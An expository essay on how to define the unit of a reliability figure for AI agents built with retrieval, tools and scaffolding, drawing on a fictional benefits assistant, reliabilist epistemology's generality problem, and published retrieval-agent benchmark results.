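# Choosing the unit when reporting the reliability of AI systems with retrieval, tools and scaffolding

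## What does a reliability figure describe?

The reliability of a process is the probability that it meets its success criterion over a specified class of occasions. Engineers have long reported such figures for valves and aircraft parts. Developers and evaluators now report them for software built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Much of this software searches documents, runs other programs and works through many steps before it returns a result. Such software is called an AI agent. An agent contains several processes, each with its own success rate. The statement "this system is 95% reliable" doesn't specify which process the 95% describes, and a buyer who guesses wrong may rely on the system for something nobody measured.

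### One run of a benefits assistant

A benefits office puts an assistant on its website (the office, its rules and its numbers are fictional). A claimant who receives £120 a week asks what will happen to her payment if she takes a job at £210 a week. Under the rule in the office's handbook, the first £60 of weekly earnings does not count, and the payment falls by 50p for every pound above that. The right answer is that her payment will fall by £75, to £45 a week.

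The software first assembles a context, which is all the text the model will receive: the office's standing instructions, a description of the two available tools (a document search and a calculator), and the question. The model outputs a request for a search on earnings and weekly payments. The software runs the search, and the retriever, the component that finds relevant text, returns four passages from the handbook. The software adds them to its record of the run and calls the model again with the longer context. The model then outputs a sum, (210 − 60) × 0.5. The software passes it to the calculator and records the result, 75. On the next call, the model produces a draft answer: the payment will fall by £75, to £45.

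A checker then compares the draft with the retrieved passages. The checker is another language model call with its own instructions, and it returns either an acceptance or an objection. The software adds any objection to the context and repeats the process. An acceptance ends the run, and the claimant gets her answer. If five drafts fail, the software stops and refers her to a member of staff.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in a commercial product, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent builds a prompt, and the model produces either a final message or a tool request. If the model requests a tool, the agent executes the request, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The run ends when the model produces a message with no tool request. The benefits assistant also requires the checker's acceptance before it stops, which makes the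 stopping rule one more thing that can go wrong.

The model in this story only produces text. That text proposes a search, and other software acts on the proposal. The formal description of an agent in *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the model's proposals from the executed actions, and allows a single model call to lead to several actions or none. The separation matters when something fails. If the model's output names the right section of the handbook but the software cuts the query short, the error is in the action, not the proposal.

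The software that does all this around the model is the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, observe that the literature treats "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms. There is more agreement about what a scaffold contains. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists among its parts a context manager, which controls what enters the model's context and in what form; a control loop, which schedules steps, retries and stopping; and a store for the run's state and the files it produces. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) argues for a core set of such parts by removing them one at a time. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without a tool interface, the model cannot read or change anything outside its context. Without context management, search results and tool outputs pile up over a long task until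 the useful ones get lost among the rest.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds permissions, budgets and recovery from failure to the list. In the benefits assistant, the scaffold therefore includes the choice to retrieve four passages rather than ten, the limit of five drafts and the wording of the checker's instructions. The office can change any of these without changing the model, and doing so may change the share of right answers, sometimes by a good deal.

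### Component, pipeline, whole system

A component is a part with its own input and output. The retriever, for example, takes a query and returns passages. The calculator and a single call to the model are also components.

The pipeline is a fixed configuration of model, retrieval, tools and scaffold, run from task to final result. For the assistant, a run begins with the claimant's question and ends with the accepted answer or the referral. Most published agent scores describe a pipeline of this kind, whatever name the results table lists them under. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states: "When we evaluate 'an agent,' we're evaluating the harness and the model working together."

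The whole system is the pipeline as deployed, with its safeguards, permissions, infrastructure and users. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that reliability claims should describe this whole system, because interactions among its parts can determine how it performs. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, although no component appears to have failed when examined alone.

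Suppose the benefits office tests its assistant on 1,000 questions. The retriever's first search returns the passage that governs the case for 950 of them, and the pipeline ends with the right answer for 910. The office then opens the service to the public, and 840 of the first 1,000 claimants leave with the right answer. Some of the others meet an outage, mistype their earnings, or ask about a rule that changed the week before. "95% reliable" therefore describes the retriever, while the pipeline is 91% reliable and the whole system 84%. A pipeline can also be more reliable than its retriever. If the first search returned the right passage for only 850 questions, the pipeline might still answer 950 correctly, because the checker rejects unsupported drafts and the loop searches again.

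All these figures can come from the same runs. One claimant's question involves a search by the retriever, a run of the pipeline and a use of the website, and nothing in the event determines which of these is the process to count. Philosophers of knowledge call this the generality problem.

### Boundary, occasions, denominator

The figures of 910 and 840 differ in their inputs as well as their boundaries. The office wrote the test questions, whereas the public service received whatever claimants typed. To say what a figure describes, an evaluator has to state a unit, which consists of a boundary, a class of occasions and a denominator.

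The boundary defines what is part of the process. For a pipeline, this includes details that look like test conditions. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the prompt format, model settings and execution context as part of what an evaluation measures. The boundary also specifies the pipeline's version. Pan and colleagues call for retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, since evidence about the old configuration may not hold for the new one.

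A report should specify what falls outside the unit as carefully as what falls inside it. Zhang and colleagues leave the environment and the success criteria outside the harness. Suppose the office's handbook misprints the £60 allowance, and an assistant that follows the handbook faithfully gives the wrong sum. That run counts as a success in a figure for the pipeline measured against the handbook, but as a failure in a figure for the whole system measured against the law.

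The class of occasions is the set over which the probability is taken. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates two such classes in its publication AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 explains that *benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The office's 91% is an exact count for the 1,000 questions on one pass. It is less certain as an estimate for all the questions of the same sort that claimants could ask, because the office might have picked a different 1,000. Even this wider universe contains only questions like those in the test. If the office wrote all 1,000 in tidy English with the earnings stated, neither version of the figure covers a claimant who writes two confused lines and leaves the earnings out.

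Repeated attempts at the same question form a further class of occasions, distinct from attempts at new questions, because language models usually give varying output for the same input. An assistant can have a rate of 91% on 1,000 questions because it gets each one right about nine times in ten, or because it always gets 910 right and the other 90 wrong. In the second case, a claimant with one of those 90 questions gains nothing by asking again.

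The denominator of a failure rate is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Suppose an assistant gives 60 wrong answers in a week, each in a different session. That week there were 600 sessions, in which users asked 1,000 questions and the software took 9,000 steps. The assistant therefore failed in 10% of sessions, answered 6% of questions wrongly, and gave one wrong answer for every 150 steps. All three figures are correct, and a supplier can choose which to report. Engineers call the denominator exposure. Pan and colleagues mention miles driven, task-hours and tool calls as candidates for AI systems, and warn that incident counts without any exposure are not rates.

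In the tested version of the assistant, the retriever's first search returned the governing passage for 95% of the office's 1,000 test questions. Stating the unit this way takes many more words than "95% reliable", but it makes the figure harder to misapply.

### What counts as a success

The unit determines which events to count, but evaluators also need a way to judge which of them succeeded. A run is one pass through the pipeline, from task to final result. The success criterion is the condition a run must meet, and the scorer is the procedure for deciding whether it did. The scorer can be a program that compares answers, a language model with a marking scheme, or a person. A run that an evaluator makes as an attempt at a set task is called a trial, and evaluators make several trials per task because results vary.

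Changing the criterion for success can change the reliability figure, even when the runs are the same. Among the office's 1,000 test questions, 910 ended in a right answer, 40 in a referral to staff and 50 in a wrong answer. The pipeline is 91% reliable if success means that the claimant learns the right sum, and 95% reliable if success means that the pipeline does not mislead her, since referrals then count as successes. Pan and colleagues lean towards the second count, at least for referrals made for a reason. They treat it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a human. An office with no staff to receive referrals may not count them as successes.

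The scorer can err even when everyone agrees on the criterion. A program that looks for "£45" will fail an answer that gives the sum in words. The scorer is also easy to confuse with the checker, since both may be language models with similar instructions. The checker is part of the pipeline and affects what the claimant sees, while the scorer affects only the evaluator's record. Using the same model and instructions for both would probably hide errors, because a mistake that gets past the checker is likely to get past the scorer too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that evaluation logs include the scorer's input, marking scheme and decision alongside the agent's submission, which at least lets readers look for such cases.

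A reliability figure also depends on what the scorer examines. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a trial with its outputs, tool calls and intermediate results, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Bolin makes a similar point about coding agents, whose main output is often the code they leave on the user's machine rather than the closing message. For the benefits assistant, the outcome is the answer that reaches the claimant. A transcript can record a correct draft and the checker's acceptance even when a dropped connection leaves her with an empty page, in which case the pipeline has succeeded but the whole system has failed.

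The sources disagree on whether a correct outcome is enough. Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Pan and colleagues still count a correct answer as a reasoning failure if it follows an invalid chain of reasoning. Suppose the search misses the rule about earnings, but the model outputs the correct 50p rate anyway because it picked up that figure from its training text. A scorer that checks only the outcome passes the run. That result is appropriate if the office wants to know how often claimants are told the right sum this year, but it is a poor guide if the office must cite the rule on appeal, or if the rate changes in April, when the same run would produce a wrong answer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which criterion to adopt, and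 an evaluator can report both counts. However, a path scorer that expects certain steps in a certain order will also fail some sound runs.

### The reliability of a system and of a ranking

Researchers also use "reliability" for other quantities. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and deliberately keep all four independent of raw accuracy. One of their measures takes the share *p* of repeated runs that succeed on each task, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages the results over tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. An assistant that gives every part-time worker the same wrong sum would therefore be perfectly consistent on this measure. The measure is useful because steady failures are easier to find and plan around than erratic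 ones, but it is not the probability of a right answer.

A reliability figure can also describe a measurement, such as a leaderboard, rather than the AI system being measured. Hardy and colleagues note that most work on agent reliability examines whether a fixed agent behaves the same way across repeated runs or small changes to the task. They instead study ranking reliability, which is whether a ranking of models or systems would persist under new tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks. Pan and colleagues likewise observe that an evaluation design has its own reliability, because rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, their mix of difficulty and the judge.

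The ranking of models can change even when each assistant remains dependable. Suppose the office tries three models in its scaffold and finds the same order, A ahead of B ahead of C, each time it repeats the test. It then raises the number of retrieved passages from four to ten, and B moves ahead of A because B makes better use of a long context. Each assistant may still be dependable on its own terms. How much the change in ranking matters depends on what the office is buying. Hardy and colleagues treat the fit between a model and a scaffold as signal when someone is choosing a complete system to deploy, and as error when someone wants to rank the models apart from any scaffold. An office that will run model A with four passages can use the original test, but one that wants a model for three other services, each with its own scaffold, needs a different test.

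## Which process does a single run belong to?

Before the benefits office can count a run of its assistant, it must decide what the run is an instance of. Suppose the 1,000 test questions include the one from the claimant who was offered a £210 job. Her run is one of 1,000 runs of the pipeline, 910 of which gave a correct answer. It is also one of 400 runs on questions about earnings, 380 of them correct, and one of 100 runs on questions about starting a job, 84 of them correct. All three descriptions of her run are true, so the process that produced her answer is 91%, 95% or 84% reliable depending on which one the office picks.

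Philosophers ran into this difficulty while trying to say when a belief is justified. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation have something in common: they often lead to error. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief gets its justification from the reliability of the process that produced it, a view now called process reliabilism. (For processes that start from other beliefs, he asked how often they give a true belief when their inputs are true, an idea that returns with the scores of single components.)

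Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give a simple case. Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process, which can occur again, has a success rate. But her process belongs to many types, including seeing, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. People generally do the last of these badly, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass. Until the reliabilist says which type counts, the theory has no consequences for Smith's belief or anyone else's.

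Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle instead of picking a type case by case. The reliability of the types it picks must fit how well justified the beliefs are. And it must rest on the reliability of the process, without bringing in another standard, such as the quality of the evidence, under a new name. They judged the prospects of meeting all three "worse than bleak", though several philosophers have tried since.

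### Proposed answers, tried on the assistant

These proposals are about human beliefs, so the test case is the claimant's belief that her payment will fall to £45, which she formed by reading the assistant's answer.

Comesaña (2006) takes the relevant type of process to be forming a certain belief on the basis of certain evidence. The claimant's evidence is that the assistant gave the figure of £45, so her process is believing that figure because the assistant gave it. This type includes runs where the retriever found the rule about earnings and runs where the model produced the 50p rate from its training text, because she cannot tell them apart. This is awkward for an evaluator, because the process would stay the same if the office replaced the model behind the website, but adding a quotation from the handbook to each answer would give claimants new evidence and hence a new process.

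Olsson and Jönsson instead take the relevant type from the way people ordinarily describe how someone came to a belief. People tend to choose the same verbs, such as seeing, hearing or speculating, and Jönsson tested this convergence in experiments. Most people would probably say that the claimant asked the assistant, and that description again covers every answer the assistant gives.

A description that everyone agrees on can also be wrong. Conee and Feldman raise this problem against an earlier proposal that the speaker's context selects the type. In their example, Jones sees Smith name a bird after a brief glimpse in poor light and concludes that Smith's belief is not justified, but Smith had recognised the bird's song. The relevant process is the one Smith used, whatever Jones had in mind. The office's manager could make the same mistake by describing a run as "looking up the handbook"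 when the search missed the rule.

Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* explains and tries to repair a statistical proposal that James Beebe made in 2004. Beebe first groups processes that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, on the same kind of cognitive system. He then divides the group wherever doing so changes the probability of a true belief. The relevant type is the broadest class that no such division can split further. The assistant's runs can be divided in the same way. The 1,000 test runs divide into those about earnings and the rest, because the success rate changes from 91% to 95%. The earnings runs divide again, because questions about starting a job have a rate of 84%. If the rate for those questions is the same on Wednesdays, the runs are not divided further by day of the week.

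But the division need not stop there. As Dutant and Olsson pointed out in 2013, one can always divide a class into the cases that came out true and those that came out false. The 100 questions about starting a job then become 84 with a success rate of 100% and 16 with a rate of zero. Every true belief now comes from a perfectly reliable process, and reliability means no more than truth. Banning descriptions that mention the result does not help much, because other descriptions, such as "runs of the assistant that staff never had to correct", pick out almost the same cases.

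Kampa's repair allows a division only if it marks a narrower problem, a narrower procedure or a narrower kind of system. Dividing runs by whether the belief came out true, or by whether they happened on a Wednesday, marks none of these. If a type has produced three true beliefs and two false ones, and its subtypes differ in none of the three respects, it keeps its rate of 60%. This blocks the collapse, but the rate can still depend on what counts as one problem. The claimant's figure is 84% if working out the effect of a new job is a different problem from working out the effect of a pay rise, and 95% if it is the same problem. Kampa distinguishes problems partly by their inputs, which helps to separate seeing in good light from seeing in bad light but doesn't settle how finely to divide the questions put to a benefits office.

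Lyons's *Algorithm and Parameters* takes its process types from cognitive psychology. Two beliefs come from the same process if the same step-by-step procedure (the algorithm) produced them, with the same values for the variables that systematically affect processing (the parameters). Looking up the answer in a table, repeated addition and the method taught at school are three different algorithms for multiplying two numbers. Parameters include attention and mood. Whether the result is true doesn't affect the processing, so it isn't a parameter, and this scheme therefore also avoids the collapse.

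For the claimant, Lyons's scheme gives another broad type, since she reads and accepts every answer in the same way. The scheme is more useful when applied, by analogy, to the software. Two runs, even on different days, then belong to the same process if they use the same model, loop and tools with the same settings, such as four retrieved passages and at most five drafts. Raising the number of passages to ten creates a new process. This is close to what evaluators mean by a pipeline, and they could adopt it more easily than the other three proposals. But reliability depends on both a process and an environment, and Lyons deliberately identifies only the process.

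### Which occasions count

The missing part matters a great deal for machine learning systems, which are programs that adjust themselves to fit a set of examples. Consider a person who cannot see a picture and believes whatever label an image classifier gives it. She knows only that the classifier did well in tests. An argument from her situation shows why the range of occasions needs a choice of its own:

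1. Her process is the same for every picture, because she does the same thing each time.
2. The classifier may be right about nearly all the pictures it meets in ordinary use and wrong about most of the pictures it could possibly receive.
3. If reliability covered all possible inputs, her process would be unreliable, and she could never gain a justified belief from the classifier.
4. People do gain justified beliefs from such systems in ordinary use.
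5. Reliability must therefore cover a smaller range of inputs, and the type of process does not determine which.

Alcorn and colleagues (2019) provide good evidence for the second step. They showed a classifier images of vehicles turned into different positions. It classified the typical positions perfectly but got 97% of the possible ones wrong, and it labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough.

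Narrowing the type, say to "believing the label on a picture of an upright vehicle", might avoid the conclusion. The first two proposals and Lyons's do not allow this, because the user has no evidence about the vehicle's position and her thinking does not respond to it. Beebe's allows it, but risks dividing the cases until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. The fourth step is easier to doubt. A critic could say that a user who can't tell which pictures the classifier handles well is merely lucky when it is right. Evaluators do not have to settle that dispute, because they need only the second step. One system that works in one way can have very different success rates over different ranges. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found this in software that classified faces by gender. Its accuracy was about 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for the group with the lowest accuracy.

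One suggestion is to set the range as cases whose input resembles the actual input and whose output has, or should have had, similar content. For the claimant, these would be other questions about starting a job at a stated wage. They would include questions where the sort of answer she got was correct but the assistant gave a different one, so that its misses count too. The range also needs a minimum size. Someone who multiplies by adding gets 2 × 2 right, and would count as perfectly reliable if the range contained only that problem.

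Reliability can also depend on the period considered, an issue that Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, separates from the choice of type. Storm forecasts, for example, became more accurate with better instruments and may become less accurate as the climate changes. Frise considers several rules for choosing the period, including one that counts everything a process has produced so far and one that counts only what it produces near the time in question. Suppose the assistant answers 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly between January and March. The benefit rules change in April, and it then answers 600 of 1,000 correctly. At the end of April its rate is 87% on the first rule and about 60% on the second. The second figure is more relevant to a claimant who asks in May, unless the office has updated the handbook since. Frise finds fault with all of these rules as a basis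 for justification, but an evaluator can report the dates that a rate covers.

Frise notes that choosing a type and choosing a period both look like versions of the reference class problem in probability. A single event has no one probability until somebody picks the class to count it in. The claimant faces this problem when she wants to know how likely *her* answer is to be right.

The narrowest class of test questions that fits a user's question may contain too few cases to show how reliable the assistant is. Suppose only four test questions match hers in every respect the testers can think of, and the assistant got all four right. She has learned little, because an assistant that is right half the time would do that once in sixteen attempts. More testing would reduce this uncertainty, but she still wouldn't know which respects should have to match.

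### From the tested setting to a new one

Some philosophers have applied reliabilism to software directly. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if she cannot see how it works. Durán says that reliability depends on more than track record, so he also looks for what he calls reliability indicators. Some concern technical performance, such as validation against data from earlier patients. Others concern the algorithm's fit with scientific theory and expert knowledge, or its reception by communities that debate and try to replicate its results.

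Durán's main example shows why he requires more than accuracy. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a classifier on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and reported about 95% accuracy. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the classifier was not connected to any established account of either. The example also shows how one run can be described as two different processes. The 95% score applies to the process of sorting certain photographs into two labelled groups, but Wu and Zhang drew conclusions about a process of recognising criminals, which their test did not measure.

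Durán also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, though according to some reports IBM exaggerated how well. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors. Computational reliabilism can accommodate this because the weight of each indicator varies with the context. It lists kinds of evidence that can support a claim of reliability, but evaluators still have to say which process the claim is about and where it is supposed to hold.

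Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, give the local and the wider claim separate names. *Ensemble-reliability* is a machine learning system's disposition to give adequate outputs consistently in its original context, and *use-reliability* is its disposition to do so in a new one. Their model is drug development, in which trials gradually find the doses, patients and outcomes for which a molecule is useful. They propose that developers similarly document a system's data, equipment and intended users, the performance measures and the reasons for choosing them, and the intended purpose of the outputs. Someone who wants to use the system elsewhere can then compare the two settings.

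Suppose a second benefits office wants to adopt the assistant. It has its own handbook, and many of its claimants are students. The first office's 91% supports a claim of ensemble-reliability, but the second office needs evidence of use-reliability because its questions and the rules for answering them are different. It could at least use the first office's documents to see where to look for differences. It would then have to judge whether the two settings are similar enough, which Ratti and Zuchowski compare to a doctor judging whether a patient is enough like the people in a trial. They do not say how similar the settings must be. They support their proposal with past failures that better documentation might have exposed, which is weaker evidence than a trial of whether such documents predict performance elsewhere.

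The purpose of a prediction can matter as much as the setting. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as low risk. Its data came from hospitals that treated these patients intensively, so its predictions reflected the treatment as well as the disease. A hospital deciding whom to treat first needs to know the risk without that treatment, so using the model's ranking for that decision would have been dangerous.

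### Fixing the unit by purpose

Evaluators can answer the generality problem by choosing the boundary, occasions and denominator that bear on the decision at hand. A different decision may call for a different unit, and then both reliability figures can be correct. Epistemologists cannot use this answer, because whether Smith is justified should not depend on what somebody else wants to do with the information. Process reliabilism therefore needs one relevant type for each belief.

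Conee and Feldman themselves describe a case in which it is clear what "the process" refers to. Jones can start his old car by rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, or praying and turning the key, and he says only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which process he means because he has listed the alternatives. Ordinary claims about knowledge don't come with such a list, but a test report can include one.

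More than one unit can suit the same purpose. Ernest Sosa suggested that the relevant types are those about which a community can usefully generalise, and Conee and Feldman replied that several types may be useful in that way. Similarly, if the office is deciding whether to open the service to the public, the rate for all questions is useful, and so are the rates for earnings and for new jobs. An evaluator can report all three, which a theory of justification could not do without giving three verdicts on one belief. But an evaluator can also choose units badly, and the philosophers' objections show how.

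A unit may be too narrow to repeat. Kampa discusses a type of inference so exactly specified that it has only one instance, which makes it either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Evaluators of software can partly avoid this problem, because the office can send the assistant the same question a hundred times, whereas Smith cannot repeat an afternoon. But those hundred runs would concern only one question, and might not show that the assistant can work out benefits. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who identifies elms by counting the notches on a leaf and dividing by six, because he believes that nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have that many notches, the type "this leaf leads to this belief" is perfectly reliable, however silly his method. A model that has memorised the answer to a test question would be just as reliable on a unit consisting of that question, but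 would fail when the wage changed. An office with future claimants to serve has a reason to reject such a narrow unit, because none of its decisions concerns a single question.

A unit can also be too broad to be informative. Kampa's example is inference in general, which includes both careful reasoning and hasty generalisation. The office's 91% is a milder case, because it doesn't show that the rate is only 84% for people starting a job. It may still be the right figure for estimating how many of the test's questions will need a correction overall, but it becomes misleading if the public asks a different mixture of questions. The assistant was right on 826 of the 900 test questions that were not about starting a job, or about 92%. If half of the public's questions are about starting a job and the rates stay the same, the overall rate falls to about 88%, even though the assistant has not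 changed.

The appeal to purpose gives the least protection against choosing the unit after seeing the results. Conee and Feldman compare the reliabilist's "relevant type" to the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races. If one names the suitable features only after each race, the claim explains nothing. Lyons worries that reliabilists do something similar when they decide whether a belief is justified and then pick a process with a matching degree of reliability. A supplier can do the same with test scores. Suppose an assistant has a 91% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, and the supplier sorts 1,000 questions into 20 topics of 50. The chance that at least one topic scores 98% or more is about two in three. The supplier can then advertise the assistant as a specialist in that topic. The purpose sounds reasonable and the score is a correct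 count, but the supplier chose the purpose by looking for the highest score.

An evaluator can prevent this by writing down the unit before the test. Patterns that turn up later still deserve attention, and the weakness on new jobs may matter to many claimants. But if the office first noticed that weakness while reading its results, the figure of 84% comes from the same 1,000 questions it searched to find the pattern, so the true rate may well be closer to the average. Before it publishes that figure or redesigns the assistant around it, the office should write new questions about starting a job and run the test again.

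## What can be concluded from a score for the retriever, the tool or the model alone?

A second test could confirm that the benefits assistant is weak on questions about starting a job, but it would not show which part to repair. For that, the office needs scores for the parts. It already has one for the retriever, whose first search returned the governing passage for 95% of the test questions. It could also paste the right passage into the model's context and count how often the model works out the right payment, or send the calculator a thousand sums and check the answers. These scores take little effort to collect and are often high, but they are easy to misread because most of them measure how a part performs once something else has gone right.

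### Right outputs from right inputs

Goldman's test for reasoning counts only the cases where the starting beliefs are true, so good reasoning doesn't fail because of false premises. He called reasoning that passes this test *conditionally* reliable. Perception doesn't start from other beliefs, so it has to be reliable without that condition.

A component's conditional reliability is how often its output is right when its input is right. The calculator's conditional reliability is close to perfect, but if the model omits the £60 allowance and sends 210 × 0.5, the calculator returns 105, which is the right product but the wrong reduction in benefit. The model's score when given the right passage is conditional on successful retrieval. Even the retriever's 95% depends on the model, because the model writes the search query.

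A model's score when it is given the evidence can be far higher than the whole pipeline's score. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and people verified which documents held the evidence for each question. When the prompt contained all the evidence, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and the open model Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. When the models had to search for the evidence with the best retriever in the study, they scored 35.4% and 10.4%. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, although it was instructed to use the search tool. The first test could not have shown this, because it measured how well the models read evidence they were given.

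An evaluator also has to define a right input. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four models passages containing the answers to questions that each model had earlier got wrong from memory. Given only the passages, one model, Nemotron, answered 73.2% of its 523 questions correctly. It answered 57.2% correctly when the conversation also included its earlier wrong answer, stated confidently, and 40.3% when a user insisted that the wrong answer was right. The confident statement lowered the other three models' scores by at most two percentage points. A score for "the model given the right passage" therefore covers only the kinds of conversation in the test, and an office whose claimants argue with the assistant needs to test those conversations too.

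The same study shows that a conditional score may not hold in a pipeline. With a decisive passage in the context and no search tool, the models Nemotron and Qwen3.5 were right in 93 of 104 runs and 89 of 100 runs respectively. The researchers then supplied the same passages at the start of runs in which the agent could also search. Qwen3.5 was right in 44 of 50 runs, about as often as before, but Nemotron was right in only 21 of 51. In 19 of those 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer, although the passage was in its context throughout. The study used only about 25 selected questions, but a fall from 89% to 41% is unlikely to be due to chance. The isolated test could not have revealed this failure because the model had no search tool.

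### Three scores for retrieval

*Recall at k* is the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first *k* results of a search. If six documents are relevant to a question and three appear in the first five results, recall at 5 is 50%. *Faithfulness* is how well the retrieved passages support the answer's claims. *End-to-end correctness* is the share of runs that end in a correct answer. A system can score high on any of these measures and low on another.

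Better recall may do little to improve accuracy. Pagadala and colleagues gave two search agents 20 results per search instead of five. Recall of the documents containing the answer rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 6, so a modest gain is still possible. One likely obstacle is that the agents saw only a title and a short preview of each result and had to open a page to read more. When the researchers put a page with the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only about 40% of runs.

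A faithful answer can also be wrong, as when the assistant follows a misprint in the handbook. A system can be correct without help from retrieval, as when the model supplies the 50p rate from its training text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two equally accurate versions of a search agent, one that answers from the text it finds and one that ignores the search tool and answers from memory. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) detects answers from memory by removing the supporting passages from the collection and counting how often the system is still correct, a result it calls a "gold leak".

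Recall and accuracy can move in opposite directions, so a team that judges a change by recall alone may reject one that improves accuracy. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the BrowseComp-Plus questions. The agent normally saw only the opening of each document. When they added a tool for reading whole documents, the agent searched less and read more. With one retriever, recall fell from 62.8% to 60.2%, but accuracy rose from 47.6% to 52.9%.

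Recall should also be reported with the unit it was measured over, such as a single search or a whole run. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the BM25 retriever found 1.2% of the evidence documents in its first five results when the query was the full question. Over whole runs with GPT-5, which made about 23 searches per question, the same retriever found 61.7%. The second figure depends on the agent's queries and how many it made, as well as on the retriever.

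The recall that agents accumulate over a run is a good guide to which agent will do better, but it doesn't show how much a better retriever would help a particular agent. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares several agents and finds that accuracy correlates very closely with cumulative recall (interval 0.96 to 1.00) and much less with how precisely the agents choose pages to open (0.37 to 0.62). But agents that search well may also read well, so some of the correlation with recall may come from better reading.

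Recall can stand in for correctness if the rest of the pipeline turns retrieved facts into correct answers at a steady rate. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small, older model answered questions using a memory that could supply only five facts at a time. The memory supplied the needed fact for 47.3% of questions, and the model answered 36.3% correctly. When the fact reached the model, accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 74.7% across the conditions tested. Because the researchers had measured this rate and found it nearly constant, they could conclude that improving the memory was a dependable way to improve the answers. Nemotron's rate, by contrast, fell by more than half when it gained a search tool.

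### Changing only the retriever

An evaluator can measure what a retriever contributes by replacing it and keeping everything else the same. Chen and colleagues did this with agents built on models from 2025. One retriever was BM25, a long-established method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The main alternative, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, uses a neural network to compare the meaning of the query with that of each document.

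| Model in the agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 |
| gpt-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 |

Every agent did better with the neural retriever than with BM25, but the gain ranged from 7 to 22 points, so the retriever's value depends on the agent using it. The ranking of the models also changed with the retriever. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 with BM25, but lower than both with the neural retriever.

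Meng and colleagues found that BM25's ranking against other retrievers depended on how they set it up. With an agent built on the model gpt-oss-20b, BM25 reached 25.9% accuracy on whole documents, the lowest of five retrievers. Long documents match more queries by accident because they contain more words, and BM25's usual settings correct for this too weakly when the documents are thousands of words long. Stronger correction raised accuracy to 50.6%, above the other four, but the researchers chose the settings using the test questions and warn readers about the comparison. Splitting the documents into short passages gave a more convincing result because it needed no such tuning. BM25 then reached 57.2%, again the best of the five, though with a second agent it came slightly behind two of the others.

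The agents' queries also suited BM25. One query for a question about a football match was `"90+7" attendance 61700`, a string of terms that a word-matching method handles well. When Chen and colleagues tested the retrievers on their own, they used the full question as the query, so BM25's 1.2% recall was measured on input quite unlike these agents' queries. When Meng and colleagues rewrote the agents' queries as ordinary questions, the neural retrievers improved significantly.

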